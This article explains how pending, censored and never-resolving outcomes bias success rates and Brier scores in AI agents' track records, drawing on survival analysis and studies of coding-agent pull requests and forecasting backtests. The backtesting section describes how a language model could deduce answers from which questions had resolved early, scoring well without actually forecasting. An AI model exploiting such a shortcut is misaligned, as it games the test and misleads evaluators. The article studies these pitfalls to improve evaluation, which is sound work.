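# Pending, censored and never-resolving outcomes in the track records of AI agents

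## What a pending outcome is in an AI agent's track record

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as writing and submitting code, researching a question or drafting a plan. To learn how often an agent's work turns out well, people can compute a score from its track record, which lists every task or claim they have given it, with start dates, statuses and outcomes. If every task could be checked immediately, the score would simply be the fraction that turned out well. But a forecast can take a year to come true or fail, and some work is never judged, so whoever computes the score has to decide how to treat missing outcomes.

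### Four tasks and four statuses

Suppose a company gives one agent four tasks on 2 March 2026. The company asks for a fix to its billing code, and an engineer merges the agent's change the same afternoon. It asks how likely copper is to cost more on 31 March 2027 than it does today, and the agent answers 80%. It asks for a plan to launch a new product, which the company drops on 11 April. Finally, it asks whether to change its freight carrier. The agent recommends the change and predicts lower costs, but the logistics manager reads the memo and keeps the old carrier.

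When the company reads the record on 31 May, the billing fix is *resolved*, which means that the company knows the outcome and has recorded it, in this case as a success. Other resolved outcomes are recorded as failures or, for forecasts, as yes or no. The copper forecast is *pending*, which means that it has started and has not yet resolved, but still can. The launch plan is *void* because the company closed it without a verdict when it cancelled the project. Forecasting questions that their organisers annul are also void, as are claims whose condition was not met. The freight advice is *never-resolving* because nobody will ever see what the company would have paid the other carrier.

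Resolved, pending and void are entries that someone can make in a record. Never-resolving is a fact about the task, and a record can easily miss it. Unless somebody goes back and closes the freight memo, it sits in the list looking exactly like the copper forecast. (The launch plan is never-resolving as well; the difference is that somebody closed it.)

Real records of agents' work have this ambiguity. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of work by coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project then merges or closes. The study counted a pull request as merged if it had a merge date, closed without a merge if it had only a closing date, and open if it had neither. Of the total, 71.5% were merged, 21.6% were closed without a merge, and 6.9%, or about 2,300, were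 open. Some of the open ones were new and waiting for a reviewer and others had presumably been abandoned, but the dates don't show which are which. Some analysts avoid this problem by keeping only closed cases. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), for example, uses 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected pull requests. However, dropping pending tasks can bias a success rate.

### Pending tasks as right-censored observations

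Doctors who followed patients after surgery faced the same problem. Stalpers and Kaplan (2018), in *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, discuss the surgeon William Halsted, who operated on fifty women with breast cancer between June 1889 and February 1894 and reported on them that spring. Nineteen had died, a crude survival rate of 62%. But Halsted had operated on some of the others only recently, and surviving a few weeks is poor evidence that a patient will survive three years. When Stalpers and Kaplan re-analysed the fifty cases, allowing for how long each woman had been observed, only 41% survived beyond three years. The statistician Major Greenwood had explained in 1926 that leaving out living patients with short observation makes the survival rate too low, while assuming that they all live to the end of the study makes it too high.

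In 1958 Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, gave what became the standard treatment. Meier had come to the problem through Greenwood's work on cancer, Kaplan through vacuum tubes in undersea telephone cables. In their set-up each item has a lifetime T and a limit of observation L, and the analyst sees only the smaller of the two,

t = min(T, L),

together with a mark for which one it was. If the lifetime ended first, the item is a "death"; if observation ended first, it is a "loss". Among the causes of incomplete observation they list the plain need to publish a report in reasonable time, which is also the position of anyone who scores an agent before all its results are in.

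"Death" here can stand for any event. In a track record it stands for resolution, whether as success or as failure, and the "lifetime" is the time from the task's start to that resolution. Suppose the company also gave the agent a second code change on 2 March, and on 31 May no reviewer has decided on it. T is unknown, but L is 90 days and the task was still open then, so T is greater than 90 days. Anyone who estimates what share of such changes resolve within a month must therefore count this one among those that did not. A blank cell in the record would leave out this information. Statisticians call such an observation *right-censored* because, on a timeline that runs from left to right, the event, if it comes, lies to the right of the last observation.

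The same 90 days provide very little information about the copper forecast, since everyone knew from the start that it could not resolve before March 2027. Waiting time is informative when the resolution date is open, but it is not enough by itself to determine whether the second code change will succeed. Deriving a success rate from censored waiting times requires an estimator and some assumptions.

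*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists three ways that censoring arises in cancer studies. The study may close before the patient has the event, the patient may drop out of contact, or a different event may make further follow-up impossible. All three have counterparts in an agent's record. Someone may read the record while tasks are pending, a client may stop answering, or a company may drop a product after the agent has written its launch plan. The dropped product fits least well, because calling the launch plan censored suggests that it has an outcome nobody has observed yet.

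### Work time, human time and waiting time

People who talk about "long" tasks can easily confuse three durations: how long the agent works, how long a skilled human would need for the same job, and how long it is before anyone can tell whether the work was good. For the copper forecast, these might be five minutes, two days and thirteen months.

Agents' abilities are usually measured by how long their tasks would take a human, and survival analysis has been applied to this human time too, so it is easily confused with the time an outcome stays pending. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used results from the research organisation METR to propose that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a day's work succeeds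 a quarter of the time on two days' work. Ord states that the half-life in this model is not in clock time. It describes how success falls as tasks get longer, and because METR's tasks were all scored automatically, hardly anyone had to wait for a result. Finished work is pending until its outcome is known, and neither the human time nor the agent's own working time predicts how long that takes. A test suite can score a job that would take a human a week in seconds, while a one-line forecast can stay open for years.

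How long that wait lasts depends on which event counts as the outcome. The wait can be very short if the outcome is the decision on a pull request. Among pull requests that had a decision, Nachuma and Zibran found a median wait of under one hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of merged pull requests in the same data were merged within six minutes of being opened. A decision made that quickly cannot draw on much experience with the code, and *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which the merge was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards.

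*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) starts measuring at the merge, where those figures stop. It followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests, by agents and by humans, until a later commit changed or deleted each line. Lines still untouched on 31 December 2025 were treated as right-censored, with a median follow-up of about 218 days. With every pull request weighted equally, later commits had by then modified 38.0% of Devin's lines, 34.5% of human lines and 24.1% of lines from a group of more closely supervised agents, mainly Copilot and Codex. This measure is imperfect too, because people also edit good code to extend it. But it shows that a task is pending or resolved only in relation to a stated outcome. The company's billing fix is resolved if the outcome is "merged" and pending if the outcome is "still in place after a year".

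### What a usable record holds

For a medical survival curve, Stalpers and Kaplan note, a researcher has to collect three things per patient: the first date of observation, the last date, and the patient's status on that last date. Delegated tasks can end in more ways than patients' follow-up does, and their record needs more fields. On 31 May the company's would look like this:

| Task and outcome | Start | Scheduled resolution | Status | Closed on, and why | Closed by | Agent version |
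|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing fix: merged? | 2 Mar 2026 | none | resolved, success | 2 Mar 2026, merged | engineer | 4.1 |
| Copper up by the date? (80%) | 2 Mar 2026 | 31 Mar 2027 | pending | – | – | 4.1 |
| Launch plan: sales target met? | 2 Mar 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | void | 11 Apr 2026, product dropped | product manager | 4.1 |
| Freight advice: lower costs? | 2 Mar 2026 | none | open (in fact never-resolving) | – | – | 4.1 |

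The start date needs the same definition for every task, whether that is when the task is delegated or when the agent hands in its work. The scheduled resolution date shows whether an unresolved task is overdue or not due yet. With only a start date, a one-year forecast that is still on schedule can look the same as a one-week task that was forgotten.

The reason for closure matters because tasks seldom drop out at random. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* (Zabor, Pennell and Patil, 2026) advises researchers to record why each patient's follow-up ended. Closing a study on a fixed date generally doesn't distort the estimates, but losing patients who are too ill to come to the clinic can. Similarly, a manager might cancel an agent's projects once they start to go badly. Each cancellation removes a likely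 failure from the agent's record, and readers can't see this if the outcome is marked only as "void".

The field most often missing from a track record is who closed the task. Russo avoids calling the closing of a pull request a "decision" because sometimes a bot merges it or an automatic rule closes it after a period of inactivity, and the records do not show who or what closed it. A rejection by a maintainer who read the code and a closure by a clean-up script are very different evidence about the agent. For the equivalent problem with causes of death, Zabor and colleagues ask for the source of the information and a flag for whether the cause is confirmed, presumed or unknown. A track record could use the same two fields.

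They also warn against the subtler mistake of treating the last date a patient was known to be alive as the last date the patient was known to be free of recurrence. Without a scan on that day, nobody knows whether the disease had returned. A record of delegated work therefore also needs the date on which someone last checked each open task. If nobody has checked the second code change since day 30, the company can claim only that the change took more than 30 days.

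The record includes the agent version because slow outcomes arrive after the agent has changed. The company may well be using a later release when the copper forecast resolves in 2027, but the result will be evidence about version 4.1. Work can also be attributed to an agent when a human did part of it. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent alone made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, and a human also made some in 21.8%.

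### The data cut, follow-up time and the Brier score

Each status is true as of a particular date. The *data cut* is the date on which someone reads the record and computes the score, here 31 May 2026. *Follow-up time* runs from a task's start to its resolution or, if the task is pending, to the data cut. It is less than a day for the billing fix and 90 days for the copper forecast. *Review of survival analyses published in cancer journals* (Altman and colleagues, 1995) checked whether papers reported three dates: when patients began entering the study, when they stopped, and the cut-off for the analysis.

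Two groups with different cutoff dates are not comparable, as Russo's data show. The last recorded outcome for the agents' pull requests fell on 30 July 2025, but Russo fetched the outcomes of the human pull requests in June 2026, which gave them up to eleven more months to resolve. Applying the July cutoff to both groups returned 3,163 of the 39,271 resolved human pull requests (8.1%) to open status. It also raised the main result, the ratio of agent to human variation between projects in time to resolution, from 1.39 to 1.76.

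A minimum follow-up time can also change a result by changing which tasks remain in the sample. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a second paper by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), uses the hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to be modified at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means the agent's lines last longer. For Devin it was 0.90 over all lines. Requiring at least eight months of follow-up removed 61.7% of Devin's lines, including one very large and rarely edited pull request, and the ratio rose to 1.70. The rise came from removing those lines rather than from longer observation, since dropping the same pull requests and cutting the rest off at 150 days gave 1.72. The 0.90 was also uncertain, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.89 once the analysis allowed for lines in one project changing together. Rahman and colleagues recommend reporting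 the follow-up window together with the sample it leaves.

Forecasts need a score that takes account of the stated probability. The usual one is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that lower is better. For the agent's 80% on copper the arithmetic is

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the price is higher, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is not.

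Until 31 March 2027 there is no outcome to subtract, and the forecast has no Brier score.

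## How leaving out pending tasks distorts a success rate

The usual way to score a record with pending tasks is to leave them out and divide the number of successes by the number of resolved tasks. This *resolved-only score* involves no guess about any particular task, but it is accurate only if the resolved tasks are typical of all the tasks. They often aren't, because successes and failures tend to take different amounts of time to appear.

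### The size of the bias

Suppose an agent has started N tasks, each of which will eventually succeed or fail. A share p will succeed, so p is the score that someone with unlimited patience would compute. At the data cut, a share Gs of the eventual successes and a share Gf of the eventual failures are already visible. The record therefore shows NpGs successes and N(1 − p)Gf failures. N cancels in the ratio, which leaves

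resolved-only score = pGs / (pGs + (1 − p)Gf).

If p = 0.6, Gs = 0.9 and Gf = 0.3, then 60 of 100 tasks will succeed and 40 will fail. So far, 54 of the successes and 12 of the failures are visible. The other 34 tasks are pending, and 28 of them will fail. Leaving out the pending tasks gives a success rate of 54/66, or 82%, when the agent's true rate is 60%.

The formula is easier to read as odds. The recorded ratio of successes to failures is the true ratio multiplied by Gs/Gf. In the example, the true ratio is 1.5 to 1 and a success is three times as likely to be visible as a failure, so the recorded ratio is 4.5 to 1. Unless all the tasks end the same way, the score equals p only if Gs = Gf.

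Because N cancels, giving the agent more tasks makes the score more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. The share of pending tasks is also a poor guide to the size of that bias. If only a tenth of the 60 successes and a tenth of the 40 failures were visible, 90 of the 100 tasks would be pending, and the score would be noisy but centred on the true rate of 60%. If all the successes and half the failures were visible, only 20 tasks would be pending, but the score would be 75%.

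The bias reverses when successes are slower to show. With Gs = 0.3 and Gf = 0.9, the same agent has 18 visible successes and 36 visible failures, and scores 33%. This happens whenever success means that something lasts. If the outcome is "the code is still in place after a year", a removal shows on the day it happens, while no success can show before the anniversary. The resolved-only score is then 0% from the first removal until the first anniversary, however good the agent is. (Forecasts with a deadline have a similar asymmetry, since an event can happen early but a non-event has to wait.)

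### Rejections take longer than merges

Agents' pull requests tend to be decided sooner when they are merged than when they are rejected. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,262 proposed fixes for slow-running software, of which projects had merged 625 and rejected 480 by the data cutoff. The median merge came 1.2 hours after the pull request opened, and the median rejection came after 24.3 hours. Within an hour, 49% of the merges and 22% of the rejections had happened. Within a week, 94% of the merges and 74% of the rejections had.

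These shares are real values of Gs and Gf. If all 1,105 decided fixes had opened at the same moment, the resolved-only score would have been 74% after an hour, 62% after a week and 57% once all of them were decided. The 57% is still a resolved-only score, because it leaves out the 157 fixes that were open at the data cut.

A plausible reason for the difference is that merging takes one action by someone who wants the change. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests from their operator's account, and the operator often merges the work as well. Operators merged 306 fixes themselves, 209 of them within an hour. Merges that drew a review or a comment took longer, but the median was still only 2.2 hours in Russo's data.

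A pull request is often rejected without anyone explicitly deciding to reject it. Nobody replies, and eventually someone closes it. Devin closes its own pull requests after more than seven days without activity, so these rejections cannot appear in the first week. They account for 37 of the 480 rejections.

### Quick tasks crowd out slow ones

A success rate computed only from resolved tasks can be wrong even if success and failure take equally long within each kind of task. Suppose an agent has ten quick tasks, of which 90% succeed, and ten slow ones, of which 50% succeed. All the quick tasks have resolved, but only one slow task has. On average, the resolved tasks include 9 successes from the quick tasks and 0.5 from the slow one, for a success rate of 9.5 out of 11, or 86%. The true rate across all the tasks is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

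The formula still applies. The record includes 9.5 of the 14 successes (68%) but only 1.5 of the 6 failures (25%), because most of the failures are among the slow tasks. Calculating a success rate for each kind of task and weighting it by the number of tasks started gives the right answer on average, (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%. However, the 50% rate for slow tasks must be estimated from one resolved task, so any single estimate will be either 0% or 100%.

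Success rates differ a lot between kinds of work. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, looked at 7,156 closed pull requests and found that projects accepted 84.0% of routine maintenance, 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. The mix of work can bias an early success rate only if some kinds are also decided faster than others. Speed clearly differs between agents, since decisions on Codex's pull requests came much faster than decisions on Copilot's. Nachuma and Zibran report that projects also merged more of Codex's, 82.6% against 43.0%. If someone pooled the two agents' pull requests and calculated a success rate early, most of the decided ones would be Codex's.

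The mix of agents in a dataset can even reverse the direction of a comparison. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, compared pull requests with and without a line crediting a co-author, using 71,677 pull requests by six agents. Projects merged 55.6% of those with the line and 77.5% of those without it, a gap of 21.8 points. Without Codex, which supplies half the data and hardly ever adds the line, the gap was 23.7 points in the other direction. The main analysis counted open pull requests, 8.3% of the total, as not merged. When Yu and colleagues kept only resolved pull requests, the 21.8-point gap shrank to 16.3, so about a quarter of it came from counting open pull requests as not merged.

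### Young and fast-growing records

Waiting reduces the bias, provided old tasks come to outnumber new ones. Suppose an agent starts ten tasks at the beginning of every week. Six succeed, which is known after one week, and four fail, which is known after five. At the end of week 4, the record holds 24 successes and no failures, a success rate of 100%. After ten weeks it holds 60 successes and 24 failures (71%), and after a year it holds 312 successes and 192 failures (62%, against a true rate of 60%). The failures from the latest four weeks are always missing, but they become a small part of the total.

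If the number of new tasks in a record grows by 20% a week, it doubles about every four weeks, and roughly half of all the failures are always too recent to see. The score then settles near 76% for as long as the growth continues. This applies to an agent that people have just started to use heavily.

The same mechanism can create a false upward trend. If someone plots the success rate of resolved tasks by starting week, the last few weeks include only tasks that resolved quickly, which are mostly successes. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose by 0.77 points a week over 32 weeks of closed pull requests. Devin closes stale pull requests after about a week, so missing slow rejections can't explain much of a rise that long, but they could inflate the rate in the final weeks.

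Copilot's record was young and still growing when researchers collected the data. The dataset behind most of these studies, AIDev, ends on 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). In the part of it that Pinna and colleagues used, Devin's pull requests start in December 2024 and Copilot's on 19 May 2025, and Copilot averaged 200 a week, compared with 70 for Devin. A record's age matters only relative to how long its outcomes take. Codex's pull requests start within three days of Copilot's, but few were still open at the data cut because people decided on them so fast.

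### One set of pull requests under three rules

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, counted the merged, closed and open pull requests among 8,106 bug fixes by five agents in AIDev. The last three columns show the success rate recomputed from these published counts, with open pull requests counted as failures, dropped, or counted as successes.

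| Agent | Fixes | Merged | Closed unmerged | Open | Open = failure | Open dropped | Open = success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 4,338 | 3,539 | 616 (14.2%) | 183 (4.2%) | 81.6% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,993 | 845 | 713 (35.8%) | 435 (21.8%) | 42.4% | 54.2% | 64.2% |
| Devin | 1,249 | 536 | 675 (54.0%) | 38 (3.0%) | 42.9% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| Cursor | 411 | 281 | 84 (20.4%) | 46 (11.2%) | 68.4% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
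| Claude Code | 115 | 66 | 25 (21.7%) | 24 (20.9%) | 57.4% | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| All | 8,106 | 5,267 | 2,113 (26.1%) | 726 (8.9%) | 65.0% | 71.4% | 73.9% |

Devin's success rate is half a point higher than Copilot's if open pull requests count as failures. Copilot leads by ten points if they are dropped and by eighteen if they count as successes. Switching open pull requests from failures to successes raises each agent's rate by the share of its fixes that were open, which was 3.0% for Devin and 22% for Copilot.

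Published comparisons of these two agents disagree in the same way. Across all kinds of work, Nachuma and Zibran counted open pull requests in the denominator and found a merged share of 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests and found 61.6% for Devin and 68.0% for Copilot. A reader would therefore choose Devin based on the first paper and Copilot based on the second. Pinna and colleagues also required a permissive licence and at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator, so the treatment of open pull requests is not the only difference between the papers.

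Pending tasks are easy to drop without noticing. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) gives a total of 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in this dataset, of which projects rejected 1,497, or 46.4%. The table above shows 3,768 fixes for the same four agents. The paper's total equals the number merged or closed, so it leaves out the 543 still open. Including them lowers the rejected share to 39.7%.

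### Closed without a verdict

A closed, unmerged pull request counts as a failure of the agent under all three rules. Alam and colleagues read a sample of 326 such pull requests to find out why projects closed them.

| Reason for closing | Pull requests | Stated verdict on the patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Another pull request had solved the issue | 72 | no |
| Failing tests | 59 | yes |
| Incorrect or incomplete fix | 50 | yes |
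| Inactivity | 30 | no |
| Issue low in priority or obsolete | 26 | no |
| Review begun but never completed | 18 | no |
| Maintainers rejected the fix after review | 16 | yes |
| Nobody reviewed it | 15 | no |
| No reason given | 13 | no |
| Deployment failure | 10 | yes |
| Build failure | 7 | yes |
| Other | 10 | – |

Alam and colleagues group these into technical, process-related and priority-related causes. The last column instead shows whether a person or an automatic test had stated a verdict on the patch. Of the 326 pull requests recorded as failures, 174 (53%) closed without one. Some of those patches were surely bad, and a maintainer who closes a pull request without comment may have read it carefully, but the record contains no judgment of the agent's work in these cases.

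A second group of researchers reached a similar result with their own categories. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, annotators read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear agent failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% had workflow causes such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. The share of clear failures was 48% for Codex and 24% for Devin.

Closures for inactivity matter most when comparing Devin with Copilot. Of the 30 that Alam and colleagues found, 27 were Devin's, out of 50 Devin pull requests in the sample. (Their breakdown by agent adds up to 331 rather than 326, but its inactivity figures match the text.) Devin's low share of open pull requests may therefore be mostly due to automatic closing. If a maintainer ignores a Devin fix, Devin closes it and the resolved-only score counts a failure, whereas an ignored Copilot fix can stay open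 and be left out of the score. Leaving ignored fixes open thus gives an agent a higher score than closing them.

In this sample, 54% of Devin's closed fixes were closed for inactivity, compared with 37% of its rejections in *Merged, Not Measured*. If the true share among Devin's 675 closed fixes is in that range, counting the fixes closed for inactivity as pending would raise its resolved-only score from 44.3% to between 56% and 63%. Copilot's score would barely change from 54.2%, because only 2 of its 148 sampled pull requests were closed for inactivity, so the order would flip again, putting Devin ahead. This is a rough extrapolation from small samples, and the sample may not be representative, since Devin makes up only 15% of it but 32% of all closed fixes. Still, it shows that a resolved-only score depends on who closes stale work as well as on the quality of the work.

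### Best-case and worst-case bounds

Reporting a success rate as a range avoids assuming anything about how the pending tasks will end. Suppose that, out of N tasks, s succeeded and u have unknown outcomes. The success rate is s/N if all the unknown tasks fail and (s + u)/N if they all succeed. The true rate for the N tasks must lie between these bounds, which are u/N apart, the share of tasks with unknown outcomes. In the earlier example, with 54 successes and 34 pending tasks out of 100, the bounds are 54% and 88%.

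The resolved-only score always falls within the bounds, because it amounts to assuming that pending tasks will succeed at the same rate as resolved ones. In that example, both the true 60% and the misleading 82% fall within the bounds, so a reader can't tell from the bounds alone which is correct.

The bounds can still settle many comparisons. In the table of bug fixes, the "open = failure" column gives each agent's lower bound and the "open = success" column gives its upper bound. Codex's lower bound of 81.6% is above every other agent's upper bound, so Codex ranks first however the open pull requests end. Seven of the ten pairs of agents have a definite order. The exceptions are Copilot and Devin, Copilot and Claude Code, and Cursor and Claude Code.

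Applying each rule to both agents and checking whether the order changes isn't enough, because different agents' pending tasks can turn out differently. Cursor is ahead of Claude Code in all three columns, but Claude Code would lead by 78.3% to 68.4% if all of its open fixes were merged and none of Cursor's were. A safe comparison therefore sets one agent's worst case against the other's best.

The bounds include outcomes that hardly anyone would expect. Devin is certain to fall behind Copilot if projects merge at least 71 of Copilot's 435 open fixes, or about one in six. Someone who thinks that likely can reasonably rank Copilot higher on this measure, but the ranking then depends on a judgment about the open fixes. The bounds also depend on the recorded statuses being right, and both count a fix that Devin closed after a week of silence as a known failure.

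*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) used such bounds to report an experiment in which an agent handled customer requests at a simulated bank under three sets of controls. Arm A ran only structural checks on the agent's proposed actions. Arm B also asked a language model whether to allow each action that would change something. Arm C gave that decision to a different model, which chose between fixed options. Of the 1,080 scheduled episodes, 47 ended with no usable outcome. Those outcomes will never arrive, but the arithmetic is the same as for pending tasks. The lower end of each range below counts only the known successes, and the upper end also counts every unknown outcome as a success.

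| Schedule | Episodes per arm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 270 | 121–131 | 81–88 | 70–77 |
| Different language model | 30 | 15–16 | 13–14 | 8 |
| Keyword search for documents | 60 | 15–28 | 8–11 | 9–14 |

In the main schedule, C would have reached only 77 successes even if all seven of its unknown episodes had succeeded, and B already had 81. B could not have reached A's total either. The order A, B, C therefore holds whatever the missing outcomes were, and it also holds with the different language model. With keyword search, A is still first, but either B or C could be second.

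In the keyword-search schedule, 18 of the 21 unknown outcomes occurred because requests to the model exceeded a size limit, so the missing episodes were mostly those that had accumulated the most text, not a random selection. Thirteen of the 21 were in arm A, so dropping all 21 would have meant comparing the arms on different sets of tasks.

Bounds account for missing outcomes but not for chance. Khatchadourian also compared B and C on the 77 main tasks for which every outcome in both arms was known. C's success rate was 3.0 points lower, with a 95% interval from 7.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The bounds for the whole main schedule put C between 6.7 and 1.5 points lower. The interval includes zero and the bounds don't, but the two are consistent because the bounds describe the episodes that ran, while the interval reflects how much the result could vary with a different draw of tasks.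 A company that wants to know which agent will do better on next month's work faces both kinds of uncertainty.

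## Forecasts that can come true before their deadline

The copper forecast can resolve only on 31 March 2027. If the company had asked whether copper would reach some higher price at any time before then, the forecast could resolve yes on any day but could resolve no only at the deadline. The same holds for every claim of the form "X will happen by date D", as long as X remains possible, so every such claim that has resolved before D has resolved yes. This *early-resolution bias* is the extreme case of the bias in a resolved-only score, because no outcomes can't be recorded at all until the deadline.

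### A perfect forecaster with a terrible score

Suppose a company asks its agent how likely each of a thousand suppliers is to go bankrupt within ten years. The agent answers 10% for each, which is the true probability. The bankruptcies are independent and the risk is the same each year, about 1.05%, since a 98.95% chance of surviving each year gives a 90% chance of surviving all ten.

After one year, about ten suppliers have gone bankrupt, and those are the only resolved forecasts. Each has a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, so the average is also 0.81. An agent that always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Once all thousand forecasts have resolved, the expected score is

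0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

Waiting a few more years doesn't help. After five years about 51 suppliers have failed, and the average score is still 0.81 because every forecast resolved so far has resolved yes. The average drops to about 0.09 when the ten years end and about 900 forecasts resolve no on the same day. An agent that had answered 90% for every supplier would have scored 0.01 until then and 0.73 afterward, so the company would have preferred the worse agent for ten years.

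Counting the open forecasts as noes is the opposite mistake. After one year, the correct answer of 10% would score 0.018, and an answer of 1% would score better, at 0.010, even though 1% is far too low for a ten-year period.

If the agent keeps making such forecasts, the bias shrinks but lasts a long time. Suppose it makes a hundred a year, spread evenly, for twenty years. At the end, the thousand forecasts from the first decade are all due, and 100 have resolved yes and 900 no. Of the thousand from the second decade, about 51 have resolved yes and none have resolved no. Yeses therefore make up 14.4% of the resolved forecasts, so the agent seems to have underestimated the risk. An agent that had wrongly said 14% each time would look almost perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events happen about as often as it said they would.

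Claims that something will last, such as code staying in place for a year, have the reverse bias. Metaculus, a crowd forecasting website, once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021, and the question resolved as no when the rate fell below 5% early. A record with both kinds of claim has both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### How much it matters in real data

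Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested the effect in a simulation of 100,000 independent events. Each event had its own normal distribution for when it would occur and its own deadline, drawn at random between 0 and T. The simulated forecaster knew every distribution and stated the true probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then read the forecaster's record at ten evenly spaced data cuts, the last at T.

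When the record was cut off before T, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had said. At T, when every deadline had passed, the stated probabilities matched the frequencies. Because the deadlines varied, the earlier records contained some forecasts that had resolved no, so the forecaster looked too cautious rather than absurd. This is arguably worse in practice, because most people would be suspicious of a score of 0.81 but not of a slight bias toward caution.

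Lehmann also looked for the effect in 435,259 real forecasts by 12,795 people on Metaculus. The forecasts covered 2,018 events, which were all the yes-or-no questions with a verified outcome as of August 2024. For 35 of these events (1.7%), the scheduled date had not yet arrived. One question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and they captured it in 2021. Another asked whether the US government would ban TikTok or force its sale before 2025.

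Including the 35 events raised the frequency of yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. An increase was certain because Lehmann's definition makes all 35 a yes. The increase is small for judging whether forecasters are any good, but it came from fewer than one event in fifty. In a young record of long-range forecasts, most of the resolved cases could be early ones, so the effect could be larger.

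Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record, according to Lehmann, but people who download its questions have to correct for it themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors that language models share, selected 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 and had an unambiguous outcome, at least 20 forecasters and a community prediction. A question due in 2030 could qualify only if something had settled it by the end of 2025.

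Lehmann distinguishes early-resolution bias from forecasters' temptation to shade their reports towards early events. Shading changes the forecasts, whereas early-resolution bias comes from the analyst's choice of data and disappears when the analyst chooses differently.

### When the selection gives away the answer

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test language models on past questions instead, a method called *backtesting*. They choose a past date, ask the model to forecast from there using only what people knew at the time, and score it immediately against known outcomes. Every question must have resolved by the day of the test, and a model that knows this can sometimes use that fact to work out the answer.

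*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test in 2025 could include the question with a known answer only if that answer was no. If a model can identify the test year, it can rule out yes without any information about her health.

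The problem occurs in published datasets. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A question with a deadline twelve years away can hardly resolve by January 2024 unless the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early and could be answered without forecasting. In a second dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

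Questions that resolved early as yes affect a model's score differently depending on whether the model deduces the answer from the early resolution. Suppose two models are equally good at forecasting, each with a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions, and a tenth of the test questions resolved early as yes. One model doesn't make the deduction, forecasts 10% on each of these questions, and scores 0.81 on them. The other deduces the answer and scores 0. Their overall scores are 0.26 and 0.18, even though they forecast equally well.

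Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody can trust the results while the shortcut is available. They have no proof that published claims about forecasting models would get weaker without the leaked questions. They also acknowledge that such flaws might not change the ranking of models if all the models exploited them equally, though there is no guarantee that they do.

Recent tests are still exposed to this problem. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) presents a backtest of 287 questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026. Their deadlines run up to 184 days later, to the start of 2027, but a question was eligible only if its outcome was available by mid-September. The paper's example of a question from Polymarket, a prediction market, is whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September. Polymarket questions had to resolve by 16 September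 to qualify, and this one could practically only resolve that early if the answer was yes.

Of the questions with a late cutoff, this can affect only the 111 whose cutoff is the last moment for the event to happen. For 48 of the 287, the cutoff is the deadline for publishing a result, and a result published early can be a no as easily as a yes.

It is unclear whether any model deduced answers this way. The prompt told agents that the outcome was still open, but the software that ran the two GPT-6 models also showed them the date of the run. Without search tools, however, the best of the eight main models scored only 55 on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Models that had deduced many of the answers should have scored higher.

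### Waiting until the claim is due

The simplest fix is to score a claim only once its deadline has passed. Lehmann recommends this for forecasting data. Paleka and colleagues recommend the equivalent for backtests, using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test.

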